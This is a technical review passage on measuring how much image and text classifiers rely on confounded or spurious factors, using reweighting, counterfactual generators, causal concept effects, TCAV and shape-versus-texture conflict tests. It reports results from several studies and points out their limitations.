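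Missing combinations break the third condition. If colour always follows the coin, there are no red images from tails, and the weight would be 1/0. Rare combinations make the result less reliable. If shape and colour each follow the coin 99% of the time, about 50 of the 5,000 red images come from tails, and each counts 100 times. Those 50 make up half of the total weight, so the weighted set is only about as informative as 200 equally weighted images.

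Front-door adjustment can correct for an unrecorded confounder if the factor affects the image only through a recorded intermediate step and the confounder does not affect that step directly. Little and Badawy used it in a version of the digit experiment with such a step, raising accuracy on unconfounded images from 52% to 86%. *Mechanism Learning* (2024) uses the same weights to remove the influence of several unmeasured confounders from training data. The first condition is hard to meet for visible factors. In CausalCircuit, for example, the lights can't serve as the intermediate step for the arm because the arm itself appears in the image.

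Reweighting never creates a new image, so it can estimate average effects but not the effect on a single picture. It also repeats images, and Little and Badawy warn that a network can memorise them. The tester therefore has to keep copies of the same image from appearing in both the training and test sets.

### Editing with a learned generator

A learned generator is a neural network that takes an image and a list of desired attributes and returns an altered image. It can edit images that were not drawn by a program, such as photographs. Goyal and colleagues used one type, a variational autoencoder, to estimate concept effects where exact interventions were impossible.

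The generator learns what each attribute looks like from its training images. If every old person in them has grey hair, it can't separate the look of age from grey hair. Asking for an older face will then probably change both, and if the classifier's output changes, the tester can't tell which one caused it. A few images of old people with dark hair make it possible to separate the two, but adding grey hair still matches most of the training images of old people. Reddy and colleagues point out that generating counterfactual images gets harder as confounding increases. Their method adds training terms that distinguish the features to be changed from those to be kept, and they designed it for datasets with about 95% confounding.

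Training on only one group has a similar effect. *DoubleGen* (2025) gives the example of a generator trained only on the smiling faces in CelebA. That generator produces too many faces with other attributes that are more common among smiling celebrities, so its output doesn't show how the whole collection would look if everyone smiled.

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) choose a vocabulary of concepts, such as "young", "grey hair" and "glasses". They use a causal model with explicit equations to calculate how changing one concept affects the others, and an image generator, StarGAN, to produce the resulting image. They then check whether a classifier's output changes.

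The method assumes that the concepts in the vocabulary are independent of everything else in the image and include the ones that can change the classifier's answer. The tester shouldn't choose them according to what the classifier ought to use, since that could hide unwanted behaviour. The causal model must also be true of the world.

Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their example. They picked a subset of CelebA's 40 attributes and treated the rest as independent background. StarGAN starts from the original image, which still contains the old concept values, and they checked only by eye that the new values replaced them. They used a language model to help decide which concepts cause which. They also made age and gender independent in the model, although the two are related in the data. Because "young" is a yes-or-no label, StarGAN can make someone who is nearly old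 look younger when it is meant to change only their glasses.

With those reservations, the results show how much the choice of edit matters. Adding grey hair to images of people who had none, and whom a classifier had labelled young, changed the label to old in 32% of cases (58% for men and 18% for women). The researchers note that the grey-haired images had poorer quality, which may have contributed to these changes.

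A second classifier rated attractiveness. For young women without makeup whom it had labelled unattractive, adding makeup changed the label in 35% of cases when all other concepts stayed fixed, and in 41% when the causal model also updated the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows. If the causal model is right, about 6 percentage points came from makeup's effect on those apparent shapes.

### When nobody recorded the confounder

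Different causal models can fit the same images but predict different results for an intervention. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) presents CAUVADE, a method that generates several possible results instead of choosing one model.

CAUVADE represents the hidden confounder as a set of clusters. It learns which cluster each image probably belongs to, and how the cluster and the labelled attribute together determine the image. To intervene, it samples a cluster in proportion to its overall frequency, sets the attribute and generates an image. This applies the adjustment formula with inferred clusters in place of a recorded confounder.

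The researchers then retrain the model with different values of γ, a setting that rewards uncertainty about the clusters. Each run can give a different answer, and they keep the runs that still fit the observed images. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a small γ shifts the answer in proportion to γ but worsens the training objective only in proportion to γ². Different answers can therefore fit the images almost equally well.

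For a yes-or-no attribute, simple arithmetic limits the possible answers. In their images of coloured digits, about 54% show a 1, and about 42% show a 1 on blue. Nobody knows what background the other 46% would have had if they had shown a 1. If all of those had been green, the share of blue after the intervention would be 42%, and if all had been blue, it would be 88%. The researchers created the confounding themselves, in these digits and in a resampled version of CelebA, so they also know the true values:

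| Share, after intervention | True value | Possible range | Spread of four CAUVADE runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue background, digit set to 0 | 40% | 28–82% | 49–72% |
| Blue background, digit set to 1 | 60% | 42–88% | 54–83% |
| Heavy makeup, set to not young | 33% | 26–73% | 40–57% |
| Heavy makeup, set to young | 46% | 14–67% | 39–51% |

All the runs stay within the possible range, but in two of the four rows the true value falls outside the spread of the runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee full coverage. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to distrust a single generator's answer, but agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

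CAUVADE was also tested on chest X-rays, with age and camera view as the hidden confounder. Its images had an average distance score of 284 from an unconfounded reference set, compared with 355 and 408 for two other generators. This score compares whole collections of images, so it doesn't show whether the medical details in any one X-ray are correct.

### Generated examples of a concept

Generators can also supply example images of a concept. Some explanation methods need these images to find a direction in a classifier's internal activity that represents, say, stripes. The methods then score how much that direction contributes to a label such as "zebra". *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated examples lead to the same scores as real ones.

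The comparison covered 41 concepts, 3,860 real images and four classifiers. Three generators, Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1, each made 200 images per concept. The directions from real and generated images were only partly aligned, with an average similarity between 0.54 and 0.59, where 1 means identical. The generated images of a concept also varied less than the real ones. Importance scores differed by about 0.04 on average, but this varied a lot between cases.

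The 0.04 can be compared with the result of their other experiment, in which GPT-Image-1 removed the concept from photographs of the labelled class. With real example images, this removal lowered the importance score by 0.031 on average, again with wide variation. The root-mean-square change, which also reflects the variation, is about 0.07 in both experiments. Replacing real examples with generated ones therefore changes the score about as much as removing the concept does, so the two kinds of example are not interchangeable, at least with these generators from 2024 and 2025.

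The researchers checked the removals by comparing the fall in the importance score with the fall in the classifier's probability for the class. The rank correlation between the two was 0.66. This is weak evidence that the editor removed only the concept, because an edit that damaged the whole picture could lower both. Some concepts are also hard to separate from the object; for example, it is not clear what a golf ball should look like without its roundness.

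### Checking an emulated intervention

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, note that flexible generators in general leave the counterfactual undetermined, even when they fit the images well. The researchers derive tests from properties that any correct counterfactual must have. Below, F(x, a, b) is the result of editing image x to change its attributes from a to b. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives the tests in this form.

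1. Make an edit that changes nothing. F(x, a, a) should equal x, and the classifier's output should stay the same. If the output moves by 3 points anyway, the tester can't interpret a 3-point effect from a real edit.

2. Confirm that the target changed. With a rendered image, the tester can read this from the record. For learned generators, *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) uses networks that predict each attribute from the edited image. Those networks learn from the observed data, so they can pick up the same confounding. A network trained on red circles and blue squares may accept a blue circle as a square. Training it on images without the correlation avoids this.

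3. Confirm that everything else stayed the same, apart from the effects of the target. The tester can run predictors for the other attributes too, and compare any changes with the causal model. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) also measures the overall size of the change. The edited image should move away from its old class, but no farther than real images of the new class are.

4. Undo the edit. F(F(x, a, b), b, a) should bring back x. A generator that always returns the original image gets a perfect score on this test and on the first one, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out, so neither means much unless the target has changed.

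5. Check that the result still looks like the training images. One way is to train a separate network to tell edited images from untouched ones with the same attributes. If it succeeds, the classifier under test may be responding to traces of the editing. The tester should then apply the same kind of edit to something irrelevant, such as a patch of sky, and see how much the output changes.

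## Measuring how much a classifier relies on a factor

The simplest measure of reliance is the causal concept effect, the average change in a classifier's score across counterfactual pairs. Goyal and colleagues define it as:

effect of C = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's score for one label, and C is a factor with two values, such as red (1) and green (0). E is the average over all images the program can generate. Medical researchers call the same quantity the average treatment effect when C is whether a patient gets a drug.

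To compute the effect of C, the tester makes a second version of every test image with the other value of C, then subtracts the classifier's score for the C = 0 version from its score for the C = 1 version. The effect is the average of these differences, which lies between −1 and 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. The tester needs only the classifier's outputs, so the method also works on a model whose internal workings are secret.

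### Comparing images and changing them

Suppose a program draws one bar per image. Half the bars are horizontal and half are vertical, and the orientation defines the label. Of the horizontal bars, 90% are red and 10% green. Of the vertical bars, 10% are red and 90% green. A trained classifier gives these scores for "horizontal":

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bar | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Vertical bar | 0.3 | 0.1 |

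A tester who just compares the average scores of red and green images gets a large difference, 0.68. Among the red images, 90% are horizontal, so their average score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Among the green images, 10% are horizontal, so their average is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16.

If the program instead makes every bar red, half of them are still horizontal, and the average score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If it makes every bar green, the average is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. The causal concept effect of colour is the difference, 0.20.

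The other 0.48 comes from orientation. A horizontal bar scores 0.6 higher than a vertical bar of the same colour, and horizontal bars are 80 percentage points more common among the red images than among the green ones. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.48.

With a cut-off of 0.5, this classifier labels every bar correctly whatever its colour, so the effect of colour on the decision is zero, although its effect on the score is 0.20. A report should state which effect it measures. The effect on the score is more informative about what might happen with harder images, since a faint bar that scores 0.55 in red could fall below the cut-off in green.

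Scores near 0 or 1 can also make reliance look small. A network usually computes an unbounded number and then converts it into a probability, which is the score. If a colour change adds 1 to the unbounded number, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.73, but a score of 0.99 rises only to 0.996. A tester can avoid this by comparing the unbounded numbers.

### Experiments on bars, scenes and digits

Goyal and colleagues tried the measure on three sets of images for which they could compute the true effect. The first, BARS, is the source of the example above and contains red and green bars labeled by orientation. They trained a small three-layer network on several versions of it.

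The second, COCO-Miniplaces, consists of photographs of bathrooms and showers with a cut-out object, such as a dog, pasted onto them. The label is the scene, and the object always has the same size and position. Goyal and colleagues chose these scenes because networks confuse them. When the scenes were easier to tell apart, the network learned to ignore the object.

The third, Colored-MNIST, contains coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has a typical colour, and the parameter σ controls how much the colours of individual images differ from it. When σ is small, colour strongly predicts the digit.

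The digits need a different formula because there are thirteen colours and ten labels. For each image, the researchers change the colour to each of the other twelve and average the absolute change in probability over those twelve colours and the ten labels. The maximum is 2/10 = 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten values by 1. The printed formula divides by thirteen instead of twelve, which would make the result about 8% too small if the calculation followed it.

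In the table, "99/1" means the red bar or pasted object appears in 99% of images with the first label and 1% of images with the second. The two "VAE" columns contain estimates from Goyal and colleagues' variational autoencoder.

| Training images | True effect | VAE, decoder only | VAE, encoder and decoder | Plain difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
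| Bars, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Scenes, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Scenes, 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Scenes, 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
| Digits, σ = 0.02 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.16 |
| Digits, σ = 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.118 | 0.117 |

The bar network did not use colour at all at 60/40, or at 90/10 when given enough training data. But the effect of colour was 0.47 at 98/2 and 0.58 at 99/1. A strong correlation in the training images therefore does not show that a network uses it.

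The plain difference, which compares images that have the factor with images that don't, was too high in every row. For the bars, nearly all of it comes from the mix of images, so we can learn very little about the network from it. A classifier that labels every bar correctly and ignores colour would have a plain difference of 0.20 at 60/40, 0.98 at 99/1 and 0.64 at 99/50. The measured values were 0.21, 1.00 and 0.69.

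For the digits, an effect of 0.094 is 47% of the maximum. Larger networks tended to rely more on colour than a simple network with two convolutional layers did. The tables give no margins of error, so small gaps between the columns could be due to chance.

### Why TCAV gave colour a high score

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", is the method in the last column. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed it to measure how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It has three steps:

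1. Run images with the concept, such as red things, and random images through the network, and record the activity in one layer.
2. Train a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The direction from the random images towards the concept images represents "red".
3. For each image of a class, check whether a tiny step in that direction raises the network's score for the class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does.

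The score therefore depends on the direction of each change, not its size. A network whose output rises very slightly for every image gets a score of 1. Kim and colleagues also compare scores with 0.5, since a concept that doesn't matter should raise the output about as often as it lowers it. TCAV's 0.76 for the bars is thus 0.26 above its neutral value. Its 1.00 at 99/1 does not overestimate the 0.58, because the two numbers measure different things. Still, anyone who took 0.76 to mean that the network uses colour would have been wrong.

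*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) found a likely cause in experiments with Elements, a synthetic set of images with several patterned shapes. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common. In another, only triangles were red. Training a network on the second version made its direction for "red" more similar to its direction for "triangle". Red then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although that class is not defined by colour.

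They concluded that the network probably didn't use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. This is weaker evidence than an intervention, because the classifier in the bar example also gets every image right, yet its score changes by 0.20 with the colour. Recolouring the triangles and recording the scores would have shown whether the network used red.

The review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the causal concept effect as causal and TCAV as only associative. TCAV does involve a kind of intervention, since it estimates what would happen if the network's internal activity shifted in a particular direction. But it finds that direction by association, so if the direction mixes "red" with "triangle", the shift changes both.

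### Estimating the effect with a generator

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, which turns a code, a label and a factor value into an image. Goyal and colleagues used the autoencoder in two ways.

The decoder-only estimate starts from random codes. From each code, the decoder makes two images with the same label but different factor values, and the tester compares the classifier's scores for them. For the bars and scenes, this estimate was always within about 0.06 of the true effect.

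The second estimate starts from a real image. The encoder finds the image's code, the decoder generates a version with the other factor value, and the tester compares the classifier's scores for the two images. Unlike an estimate from random codes, this one can measure the effect for a particular image or for a group, such as the images the classifier gets wrong.

But it was much less accurate where the correlation was strong. For the scenes at 99/1 it gave 0.345, about half the true 0.694. For the bars at 99/50 it gave 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39, so a tester would have concluded that the network barely used colour.

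Goyal and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. The code may retain some of the original colour or object, so the generated image changes too little. Another possibility is that flaws in the generated images affect only one side of the comparison. With the decoder alone, both images have similar flaws, which partly cancel out.

They also tested a classifier that distinguishes men from women in CelebA photographs, with blond hair as the factor. The true effect is unknown for these photographs, so they used images from StarGAN as a reference. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training set were blond, the reference effect was 0.523, the encoder–decoder estimate was 0.513, and the decoder-only estimate was 0.585. The encoder–decoder estimate is closer to the reference, which appears to reverse the earlier ranking. However, StarGAN, like the encoder–decoder, starts from a real photograph,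 so traces of the original hair colour could make both the reference and the encoder–decoder estimate too low.

For cases without a true effect, Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests and apply them to the coloured digits:

- The first checks for a large effect where there should be one. It treats the label itself as the factor, so the generator changes a 3 into a 7, for example. A good classifier's output should change almost completely. The result was 0.152, compared with a maximum of 0.2.
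- The second checks for no effect where there should be none. The researchers gave each image a random yes-or-no tag that was unrelated to anything else. The result was 0.003.

They consider both tests passed but caution that passing does not prove an estimate correct. The tests would miss the kind of error in the table. A generator that changes digits well but leaves most of the old colour in place would pass the first test, which never changes the colour. It would also pass the second, because an edit that does nothing has no effect. Confirming that the target changed, as described earlier, is more likely to catch this error.

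### When the average hides reliance

Even an exact causal concept effect is a single number, and very different classifiers can have the same one. The table shows how changing a bar from green to red affects the "horizontal" score of three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Change for horizontal bars | Change for vertical bars | Average, half horizontal | Average size, half horizontal | Average, 90% horizontal |
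|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Selective | +0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Opposing | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The opposing classifier has an average effect of zero, although recolouring changes its score for every image. Averages can hide effects in the same way in conjoint experiments, where people choose between two invented profiles, such as political candidates, with random attributes. Researchers usually report the average effect of changing one attribute. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) re-examined a survey in which 1,583 Americans each made ten such choices. The original analysis found no clear average effect of a candidate's gender in elections to Congress, and concluded that voters discriminated by gender only in presidential elections. The new analysis tested whether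 gender mattered in any way, including in combination with other attributes, and found that it did.

Exact counterfactual pairs make it easier to tell whether a classifier responds to a factor. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same image, a single pair with different scores proves that it does.

To measure how much a classifier relies on a factor, the tester can drop the minus signs before averaging, which gives the "average size" column. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, defines an "absolute" concept effect that instead averages over the reviews first and then drops the sign. This stops a change from bad food to good food from cancelling the reverse change. But if good food raised the score of half the reviews and lowered the score of the other half by the same amount, the result would still be zero.

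The average size has a weakness too, because random differences add up instead of cancelling. If the camera shifts slightly between the two images, as it does in CANDLE, even a classifier that ignores colour will get a result above zero. The tester can estimate this error by rendering pairs that differ only in the camera shift. It is also best to report the signed average, since the average size doesn't show whether red raises or lowers the score.

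### Interactions between factors

The average effect of colour, and the average size of that effect, are the same for the additive and selective classifiers, but the selective one uses colour only when the bar is horizontal. A tester can detect this interaction by computing the effect separately for horizontal and vertical bars.

This mattered in another survey, in which Americans chose which of two invented immigrants they would rather admit. The original analysis found little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans. Ham and colleagues describe a later analysis that split the answers by the respondents' ethnocentrism, meaning how much more warmly they felt about their own group than about others. Among highly ethnocentric respondents, the effect of having a skilled profession differed between Mexican and European immigrants.

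Splitting the images becomes impractical with many factors, since seven factors form 21 pairs. On a full grid, the tester can instead calculate how much of the variance in the scores comes from each factor alone and how much comes from combinations. If the selective classifier gives 0.9 to red horizontal bars and 0.1 to all others, colour alone, orientation alone and their combination each account for a third of the variance. If the additive classifier gives 0.9 to red horizontal bars, 0.1 to green vertical bars and 0.5 to the others, colour and orientation each account for half the variance, and their combination accounts for none.

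Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) also separate individual effects from joint ones in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. Their network represents each concept by its own internal vector and passes all information to the output through these vectors. They split the total effect into one part for each concept and a remainder for dependencies between concepts. During training, they penalise the network when the effects of switching on each concept separately do not add up to the effect of switching them all on.

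A similar calculation for the selective classifier shows that such a remainder can include an effect that neither factor has alone. Starting from a green vertical bar, changing only the colour or only the orientation does not affect the score, but changing both raises it by 0.8.

Rountree and colleagues stress that they measure how the internal vectors affect the output, not how the input does. If the vector for "red" also responds to triangles, its effect is not the same as the classifier's reliance on red in the image.

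### Which images to average over

Another limitation is that the effect depends on the share of bars that are horizontal. In the last column of the table, where 90% are horizontal, the effect for the selective classifier rises from 0.4 to 0.72, although the classifier hasn't changed. If only 10% were horizontal, the effect would be 0.08.

This can happen by accident when a tester changes only some of the images. In the original set, 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green bars are horizontal. Turning the red images green therefore changes the selective classifier's score by 0.72 on average, while turning the green images red changes it by 0.08. The causal concept effect is 0.4 because it averages over both groups.

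In the survey literature, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by including the joint distribution of all the other attributes in its definition of the average effect. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) describes two common ways to weight the combinations of the other attributes, either equally or by their frequency in the sample.

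Weighting every combination of factor values equally suits a comparison between classifiers, because each classifier is then tested on the same mix. A developer who wants to know how often a fault will matter should instead weight the combinations by how often they are expected in practice. Publishing the effect for each combination lets readers apply their own weights.

### Changed decisions

The share of decisions that change is sometimes more useful than the average change in score. For the CelebA classifiers, Bjøru and colleagues use the probability of sufficiency, the probability that changing a concept would change the label to a specific other label. They calculate it for a single image or for a group of images with the same current label and concept value. Because every image in such a group starts with the same label, changes in opposite directions can't cancel out.

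For a single image, the probability can lie between 0 and 1 even if the classifier always gives the same output for the same picture, because the same change can produce different pictures. For example, making someone older might or might not turn their hair grey.

This measure misses score changes that don't cross the cut-off. It would be zero for the classifier in the first bar example, despite the effect of 0.20 on the score.

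### How much reliance is right

In the bar example, orientation alone defines the label, so any reliance on colour is a mistake. In other tasks, a factor should affect the output, and the question is by how much.

Abraham and colleagues could check this because people had rated both the original and the edited restaurant reviews. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and those from BERT, an older language model, by 1.90. The same change in service raised the human ratings by 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42. The researchers describe the model's effects as well aligned with the human ones, but its effect for service was about 45% larger than the human effect.

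*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human editors with a causal model. For example, the model determines the facts about an imaginary job applicant or nurse, and a language model then writes them up as a personal statement or an interview. To change one fact, the researchers follow Pearl's three steps and generate a new text from the result. They measure sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in all the label probabilities for each text, then averaging over the texts. Opposite changes in different texts therefore don't cancel, and the maximum sensitivity is 2.

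They compared these values with the true effect of each fact on the label in the causal model. The table includes the 2024 models Qwen-2.5, which they had trained on the generated texts, and GPT-4o, which they had not.

| Fact changed | True effect | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, workplace violence | 0.484 | 0.691 | 0.724 |
| Gender, workplace violence | 1.271 | 1.314 | 0.594 |
| Age, workplace violence | 1.154 | 1.045 | 0.300 |
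| Race, job applications | 0.636 | 0.522 | 0.417 |
| Gender, job applications | 0.369 | 0.361 | 0.208 |
| Age, job applications | 0.913 | 0.503 | 0.355 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that models they had not trained on the texts react less to race, gender and age, and they suspect that developers trained those models to react less. In the first row, however, GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than the other four models in the study did.

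As with the robot arm and its lights, the numbers include indirect effects. In the causal model for job applications, gender influences the label only through other facts, such as education and work experience. GPT-4o's low sensitivity to gender could therefore mean that it gives less weight to gender itself or to those other facts.

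## Training on confounded images and testing where the link is broken

How much a network relies on a feature depends on the images it was trained on. The bar network in the last section did not use colour when 60% of the horizontal bars were red, but used it heavily when 99% were. Researchers study this effect by making a spurious feature agree with the label at a chosen rate in the training images, then testing the network on images where the correlation is absent or reversed.

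*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) has a typical design. Each image is a photograph with a small picture of clothing pasted onto it, and the label is one of ten types of clothing. The spurious feature is a coloured patch, the kind of background or a tint over the whole image. It matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set keeps the same rate as the training set. In another, the spurious feature is random, so it matches the label in only 10% of images. Other studies also use a test set in which the spurious feature never matches the label.

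Suppose a coloured patch matches the label in 95% of the training images. One invented classifier uses only the patch. Another ignores the patch and recognises the clothing 90% of the time. Their accuracy would be:

| Test images | Uses only the patch | Uses only the clothing |
|---|---|---|
| All matching | 100% | 90% |
| 95% matching, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| Random patch | 10% | 90% |
| All conflict | 0% | 90% |

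An ordinary test set corresponds to the second row, so it ranks the wrong classifier first. If a share m of the test images match, then:

accuracy = m × accuracy on matching images + (1 − m) × accuracy on conflict images

With m = 0.95, failing on every conflict image costs only 5 percentage points.

Researchers usually report two numbers for conflict images. Conflict accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier returns the label that matches the core feature. The second number is the share for which the label matches the spurious feature, called the texture-choice rate when that feature is texture. The two can add up to less than 100% because the classifier can return a third label. Both are needed because, with ten labels, a conflict accuracy of 10% could come from either guessing or relying on texture, and a texture-choice rate of 85% would rule out guessing.

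### A study of shape and texture

Park and colleagues used this test in four experiments. In the first, each image showed one of four shapes with one of four textures, and the label was the shape. Texture strongly predicted shape in the training images. The researchers trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the image, and a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how to combine them.

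| Network and training | Accuracy on matching images | Conflict accuracy | Texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, normal | 0.894 | 0.056 | 0.879 |
| Convolutional, random textures first | 0.877 | 0.812 | 0.102 |
| Transformer, normal | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.937 |
| Transformer, mixed shape cues first | – | 0.643 | 0.128 |

Both normally trained networks followed the texture, so their conflict accuracy was far below the 0.25 or so expected from guessing. Starting training with textures unrelated to shape almost eliminated the convolutional network's reliance on texture, and lowered its accuracy on matching images by less than 2 points. The transformer improved when its training began with a mixture of images that emphasised structure, such as outlines. It still gave 23% of the conflict images a label that matched neither shape nor texture, so part of its remaining error was a failure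 to recognise shapes.

Park and colleagues also tried degrading the early training images. This worked less well than making the texture uninformative, because a degraded texture can still predict the label.

The second experiment used handwritten digits filled with textures. Each network trained first at one match rate, then made a single pass through images with a strong texture correlation. Afterwards, a small convolutional network had a conflict accuracy of 0.633 if it had started at a 25% match rate, 0.125 if at 75%, and 0.032 if at 100%. A small attention-based network, which is closer to a transformer, did better, but its accuracy also fell, from 0.954 at 25% to 0.480 at 100%.

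The third experiment asked how easily a classifier picks up the texture when the rest of the network can't change. Park and colleagues took ten fixed ways of encoding an image, including raw pixels and several large pretrained networks, and trained only a simple final classifier on each. There were ten digits and ten textures. How much the texture reveals about the label, in bits, follows from the match rate p and the number of classes K:

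information = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

The table adds this quantity to their average results:

| Match rate in training | Information (bits) | Accuracy on matching images | Conflict accuracy | Texture choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 75% | 1.72 | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
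| 100% | 3.32 | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

The largest drop comes between 75% and 100%. Training pushes the classifier towards the digit only if following the texture produces errors, and those errors fall from a quarter of the training images at 75% to none at 100%.

Park and colleagues say their matching test images preserve the training correlation, but the match rate in that set must have been higher than in training. At a 50% match rate, a perfect score on the matching half would give an overall accuracy of only about 0.75 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.505), and they report 0.861. The column is best read as accuracy on images that mostly or always match.

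The last experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with textures laid over the images. With fixed encodings, conflict accuracy fell from 0.569 at a 10% match rate to 0.114 at 100%. Weak training does not explain the difference. One pretrained transformer scored about 0.89 on matching images whether it was trained at a 50% match rate or on degraded images at 100%, but its conflict accuracy was 0.725 after the first and 0.037 after the second.

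Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on these photographs. At a 10% match rate, conflict accuracy was 0.305 and texture choice was 0.068. After one further pass through images with a strong texture correlation, conflict accuracy fell to 0.047 and texture choice rose to 0.827. After 48 passes, every network classified every conflict image by its texture, regardless of its early training. The benefit of early random textures therefore did not last on photographs, and they conclude that the correlation has to stay weak throughout training.

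### What conflict images leave out

A 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues popularised conflict images, such as a knife with the texture of elephant skin. People mostly identified this image as a knife, while networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified it as an elephant. This gave convolutional networks a reputation for texture bias.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced texture bias mainly to the training data. When they trained networks to classify images whose shape and texture conflict, the networks learned to label by shape at least as easily as by texture. A standard network's shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that fit either the shape or the texture, was 19.5%. Distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping less and training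 for longer raised it to 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

The ratio leaves out the roughly 40% of pictures for which the standard network gave neither the shape nor the texture answer. The network gave the shape answer for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture answer for 48.4%.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) raises the more basic objection that conflict images measure which feature determines the prediction when two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network may encode shape well and still classify by texture when the two conflict. The alternative is to suppress one feature at a time and measure the loss in accuracy. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) used this approach and found that convolutional networks depend strongly on local shape and are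 not inherently biased towards texture.

When texture always matched the label in training on Park and colleagues' photographs, the classifiers' accuracy was 0.114 on test images with conflicting textures and 0.356 on test images with the texture removed. The classifiers could therefore identify many objects that they got wrong when the texture indicated a different label. Park and colleagues also tested images with strong textures and the object almost erased. After training at a 75% match rate, the classifiers returned the texture's label for 48% of these images. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark with adjustable spurious correlations, treats this as the harmful case, where a spurious feature alone is enough to produce a label even though the object is missing.

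### Predictivity and availability

Older experiments showed that the match rate between a feature and the label does not alone determine what a network learns. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when two features predict the label equally well, a network mostly represents the one that a simple linear rule could more easily read from the untrained network. An easy feature could even suppress a harder one that predicted the label better. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) used a version of dSprites in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, and every type of network preferred colour by a wide margin.

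*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

To vary predictivity and availability independently, they generate data from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one label and −μ for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number gives the right label, so μ = 1.28 gives 90%. They then multiply each number by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 input values and add the two results. More amplification makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity. The "core" feature here is the less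 available one, and in most of the experiments it is also the more predictive one. This meaning is looser than elsewhere in the field, because neither number defines the label.

Using the shortcut is not always a mistake, since a weaker clue can still add information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They test both on a grid of values for z_s and z_c. If A_s is the share of grid points on which a model agrees with a rule that uses only the shortcut, and A_c the same for the core feature, their measure is equivalent to:

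reliance = |2A_s − 1| − |2A_c − 1|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

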